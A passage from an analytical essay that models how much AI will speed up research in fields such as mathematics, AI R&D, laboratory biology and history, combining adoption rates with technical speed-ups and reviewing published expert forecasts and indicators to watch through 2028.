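Persuading most of the holdouts more than doubles the first field's output but raises the second's by only about a quarter. Social friction therefore matters most where the technical speed-up is large. A forecaster who can study the hiring committees and journal rules of only one field would do better to choose mathematics than entomology.

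Friction also determines how long the change takes. A rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in 3.6 years if AI spreads as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa (b = 1), and in 18 years if it spreads at the surgeons' rate (b = 0.2). If S is 3.6, the slower field would have an acceleration of 1.9 after 3.6 years, compared with 3.3 in the faster field. If S is 1.4, the accelerations would be 1.1 and 1.4.

Better AI helps a field little when few groups use AI fully. With A at 0.1, raising S from 3.6 to 10 increases the acceleration only from 1.3 to 1.9.

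Counting everyone who has ever opened a chatbot can easily overestimate A. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code by themselves. If S were 2, using the first figure for A would give an acceleration of 1.8, and using the second would give 1.2.

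A and S also tend to rise together. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the 20% of tasks that AI should be best at got two to four times as much use as the time researchers spend on them would predict. The bottom 20%, which includes most physical tasks, got almost none. Fields where AI helps a lot will therefore probably also adopt it sooner, which widens the gap between fields. Within a field, the groups with the most to gain adopt AI first, so an S measured on early adopters will be too high for the rest.

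### Where to get values of S

The same Anthropic study has the best published estimates of S by field. Its economic model assumes wide adoption, so A is close to 1 and the acceleration is roughly S. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the estimated accelerations from current AI as 2.02 in statistics, 1.96 in computing and 1.41 in chemistry. These are consistent with the study's estimate, reported in 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), that AI could take over between 27 and 52 percent of research hours, depending on the field. By Amdahl's law, that would make projects 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast if AI's part took no time.

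If AI did all the non-physical work, output in the model would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. With that much physical work, Amdahl's law would limit the increase to 2.5-fold. The model's figure is higher, presumably because it assumes that extra thinking can replace some experiments.

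Anthropic sells this product, and its researchers call these numbers scenarios, not forecasts. The model leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials and doesn't fully account for hypothesis quality. Those omissions matter more for chemistry than for statistics, so the real gap between the two fields may be wider.

### Four fields at the end of 2028

The ranges below are judgements. They cover only work by the field's own researchers (for AI R&D, those at the leading companies). The low end of each range combines the low value of A with the low value of S.

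| Field | AI can do the main tasks | A | S | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, counting verified proofs | 2026 | 0.4–0.9 | 3–10 | 1.8–9.1 |
| Mathematics, counting proofs people understand | Unclear | 0.4–0.9 | 1.2–2 | 1.1–1.9 |
| AI R&D in leading companies | 2027–2030 | 0.9–1 | 2–10 | 1.9–10 |
| Laboratory biology | Desk work by 2028, most bench work later | 0.3–0.7 | 1.1–2 | 1.0–1.7 |
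| History | Transcription now, interpretation unclear | 0.1–0.4 | 1.2–3 | 1.0–1.8 |

In mathematics, S is between about 3 and 10 if proving and writing up take 70 to 90 percent of research time and AI makes both nearly instant. A is harder to estimate. A third of the papers in De Bie's September 2026 count reported using AI for the mathematics, but that includes papers that used it only to explore an idea. Competition for jobs could push A to 0.9 within two years, while a strict norm that mathematicians understand their proofs could hold it near 0.4. Because S is so large, the gap in output between those two values of A is several times the field's former output. The gap is much smaller if only understood proofs count, because AI speeds up understanding less than it speeds up proving and writing up.

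In AI R&D, nearly all the uncertainty is in S, because adoption (A) is already close to 1. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI had accelerated the company's research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 by October 2026, so an S of 2 would be a modest improvement over two years. An S of 10 with no extra computing power would require each researcher to get 66 times as much done, according to the formula that Kwa takes from Greenblatt. That is plausible only if AI does nearly all the research.

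Laboratory biology can gain from better choices of what to test, even when the experiments are no faster. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. It succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35 percent of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. The same number of tests would therefore produce about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many binders. But two outside firms had to make and test the proteins, which still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A binder is also only an early step towards a drug, and AI helps much less with the later steps. Even an S of 2 for the whole field would therefore be a good result.

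The forecast for history depends heavily on whether technical limits or norms determine how fast automation spreads. Historians mostly read and write, so S could be fairly high, at least for scanned documents. But humanities researchers made little use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and historians have reasons to read the sources themselves.

S leaves out the research time that researchers could gain if AI took over some of their other duties. In the taxonomy of research tasks behind Anthropic's study, duties such as teaching and reviewing take up 63 percent of researchers' time. If AI took over a fifth of those duties and researchers used the freed time for research, their research time would rise by about 35 percent, even if AI did none of the research. But universities might give them more students instead.

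### Fields that wait for one another

The table treats each field separately, but AI R&D changes the first input for all the others. Suppose that at the current pace of progress, AI would be able to write convincing history at the end of 2032. If AI R&D doubled its pace now, the date would move to the end of 2029. But historians might not change their habits any faster. If b stayed at 0.5, the climb from 10 to 90 percent would still take 8.8 years, so the total wait would shrink only from about 15 years to 12.

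Slow fields can also hold back fast ones. Suppose each new drug candidate requires one prediction from computational chemists and one confirmed result from cell biologists. If the chemists accelerate by a factor of 5 and the biologists by 1.3, the number of candidates rises by a factor of only 1.3, and the extra predictions go untested. Scientists reported growing backlogs to Codreanu and colleagues, which suggests that this is already happening. The single-field formula will therefore be too optimistic for any field that depends on another field's experiments, unless the predictions are good enough that the biologists can test fewer of them per success.

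AI companies that do the research themselves need a further term:

acceleration = 1 + A(S − 1) + E

Here E is the companies' output in the field, divided by what the field would have produced without AI. If a branch of mathematics would produce 100 theorems a year and a company adds 200, E is 2. The branch then advances three times as fast even if none of its mathematicians use AI. Their own use of AI still adds a large gain. With S at 3.6, raising A from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the acceleration from 3.5 to 5.3.

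Theoretical physics may be open to outsiders in the same way. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how a former physicist challenged AI companies to do a calculation that seemed to need too much computation. A month later, Claude had done it, and no physics department had to change how it worked.

In laboratory biology, E can grow only as fast as companies can buy or build laboratory capacity. In the field of history, E stays near zero until historians accept what the companies publish.

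### What the published forecasts are about

Most published forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they help predict the date and S but not A. Patel said in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His forecast depends on fast adoption only inside AI companies and doesn't imply that historians will be using such an AI in 2030.

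Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also disagree mainly about AI R&D. In their debate, which Patel hosted two weeks later, Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50 percent, and Erdil about 20 percent, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Their crux is whether better AI can keep finding better methods with a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data, and neither position depends on journals or disciplinary norms. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, unless something slows the companies down substantially. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for such a strong feedback loop, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

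The largest panel gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes agreement before 2100, the experts' two answers together imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

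This forecast covers ability and cost, so slow adoption can't explain the twenty-year gap between the panel and Patel. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which requires success in every occupation. The panel also answered four months before an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Patel changed his mind after that result.

Anthropic's August 2026 survey also asked what AI will be able to do by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded and 39 percent of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then. On average, staff estimated that AI could cover 75 percent of their own working time by 2030, and employed adults estimated 28 percent (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026).

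Both groups could be right about their own jobs. Among those who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff but only 26 percent of other adults said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less. Many of the staff write software or do AI research, where S is high, while the public includes nurses and electricians. If so, the survey is better evidence of how uneven AI's effects are than of which group forecasts better.

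Forecasts of AI use are rarer and mostly predict slower change. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, is optimistic about the technology but expects it to add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Cowen argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of drug approval would become the limit, and he doubts that universities will adopt AI quickly. In September 2026, the newsletter Interconnects accepted the Navier–Stokes result but still expected AI to take 50 years to spread, with the AI industry then in the first five. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. All of these forecasts are about the whole economy, and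 research could easily move faster.

Only one of these forecasts compares the use of AI across scientific fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected 25 percent of physics papers to engage with AI in 2030, and 30 percent of papers in both materials science and medicine. The share in 2022 was about 3 percent. If everyone eventually adopts AI, these forecasts imply a b of about 0.3 and a main climb of about 14 years, slower than Iowa's corn but faster than antiseptic surgery. Panelists who gave lower forecasts cited older researchers' reluctance, rules on medical data, and theorists who would not mention AI in an abstract unless it was central to the paper.

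The experts disagree about each field far more than the panel's forecasts differ between fields. For materials science, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 15 to 60 percent. The measure also relies on abstracts, and some panelists noted that researchers may stop mentioning AI once everyone uses it. Widespread adoption could therefore make the forecast wrong.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

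In August and September 2025, the same panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. It happened in September 2026. A single event that was given a 10 percent chance doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable, but a quarter of the experts had given at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, and their forecasts now look much better.

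The two sides' reasons are more instructive than their numbers. Many of those with high estimates cited a January 2025 report that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though OpenAI solved it first. Many of those with low estimates pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. That delay is real, but it applies to the prize money rather than the proof.

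Other forecasts of AI ability also proved too slow. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only 5 of the 15 problems, so two lucky solutions could account for much of the surprise. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

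Few forecasts of use can be checked yet, because most are about 2030. The panel's median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 1.6 percent of the sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027. That looks too high unless the count includes drugs from older kinds of machine learning, because even rentosertib, the lung drug now in a Phase 3 trial, can't reach patients before about 2029. If it is too high, the experts underestimated what AI could do but overestimated how soon medicine could use it, as we would expect if they paid too little attention to the slow steps.

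A forecaster could correct for this record by moving the dates for ability earlier and leaving A(t) unchanged. It would be a mistake to shorten every timeline by the same factor just because AI solved a famous problem ahead of schedule.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

Another solved conjecture would do little to settle these disagreements, since Cowen and Interconnects already accept that AI will be very capable. More useful observations concern how fast AI R&D moves and what other researchers do with the results:

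| Measure | Latest value | High reading | Low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of model improvement at a leading company, by METR's method, against March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 (October 2026) | Above 6 by October 2028: a strong software loop | Below 3: Erdil's view |
| Social scientists who have adopted coding agents | 20% (early 2026) | Above 60% by early 2028: competition removes friction | Below 30%: habits and norms hold |
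| Scientists whose backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% (2026) | Above 60% in 2028: experiments are the limit | Below 25%: testing is catching up |
| Mathematics papers that declare no AI use, among those with a statement | 9% (September 2026) | Above 25% in late 2028: abstention has spread | Below 5%: it has nearly vanished |
| OpenAI's October 2026 results that outside mathematicians have explained in a peer-reviewed paper | Not yet counted | Above half by the end of 2028: understanding keeps up | Below a tenth: it doesn't |

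The thresholds for social scientists come from the diffusion curves. If adoption started at 20 percent and spread as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, it would reach 65 percent in two years. At the speed of antiseptic surgery, it would reach 27 percent. The other thresholds are rougher, and a result that falls between them should not change anyone's view much.

Each measure can mislead. METR's depends on benchmarks that may be saturated by 2028 and on a company giving evaluators access again. The abstention figure comes from only 67 papers, all with voluntary statements, and will become more reliable if publishers make statements compulsory. A smaller backlog could mean that laboratories are testing more ideas, or just that they have stopped writing down ideas they will never test. Counting confirmed results as well would show which.

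Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Whether this happens will be an early sign of how quickly AI could automate laboratory biology. A robot that can fold laundry can't necessarily handle cell cultures, but if robots are still far slower than people at such simple tasks at the end of 2027, the upper end of the range for biology becomes much less likely.

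A survey METR (2026) published in May is another early but weak indicator. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If respondents to the same question next spring answer 3 or more, that would suggest even heavy users underestimate the trend. METR suspects the answers are too high, and its own staff, who know how badly people judge their productivity with AI, gave the lowest ones.
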